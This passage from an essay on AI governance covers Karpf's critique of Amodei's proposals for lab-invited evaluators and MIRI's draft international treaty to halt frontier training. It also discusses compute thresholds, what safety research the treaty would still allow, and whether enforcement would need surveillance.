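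In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the industry should not design its own regulation. The law requires banks to admit supervisors, but evaluators invited by a lab would have far less power. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the lab. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

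He is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since the September plan already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies. In November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Amodei had warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. A law could also give evaluators public funding and bar them from joining the labs for some years. Neither measure would solve the shortage of people who understand frontier models and have never worked for the companies that build them.

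### Safety research under a full halt

Even a strict international halt would leave researchers much to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers drafted in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades.

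Many experiments on misbehaviour in small models would fall far below these limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each fragment of text. Fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 million fragments takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the lower limit. If the treaty counted only the fine-tuning, researchers could continue such work without seeking permission. They could also study the open model gpt-oss-120b, but nobody could train a new model like it, because its training took about five times the upper limit.

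The draft also prohibits research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Most interpretability and testing work would seem to be allowed. A method that made models both more obedient and more capable would be a harder case, and officials would have to decide whether its benefit to safety justified the risk. Large teams of automated safety researchers would have to run in monitored data centres, since nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s anywhere else.

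Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel as Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Under the draft, inspectors would mostly watch chips rather than people. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to attract attention. But enforcing the research ban would also involve whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. The drafters concede that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. Inspectors would have to watch more people as better training methods made smaller groups of chips dangerous.
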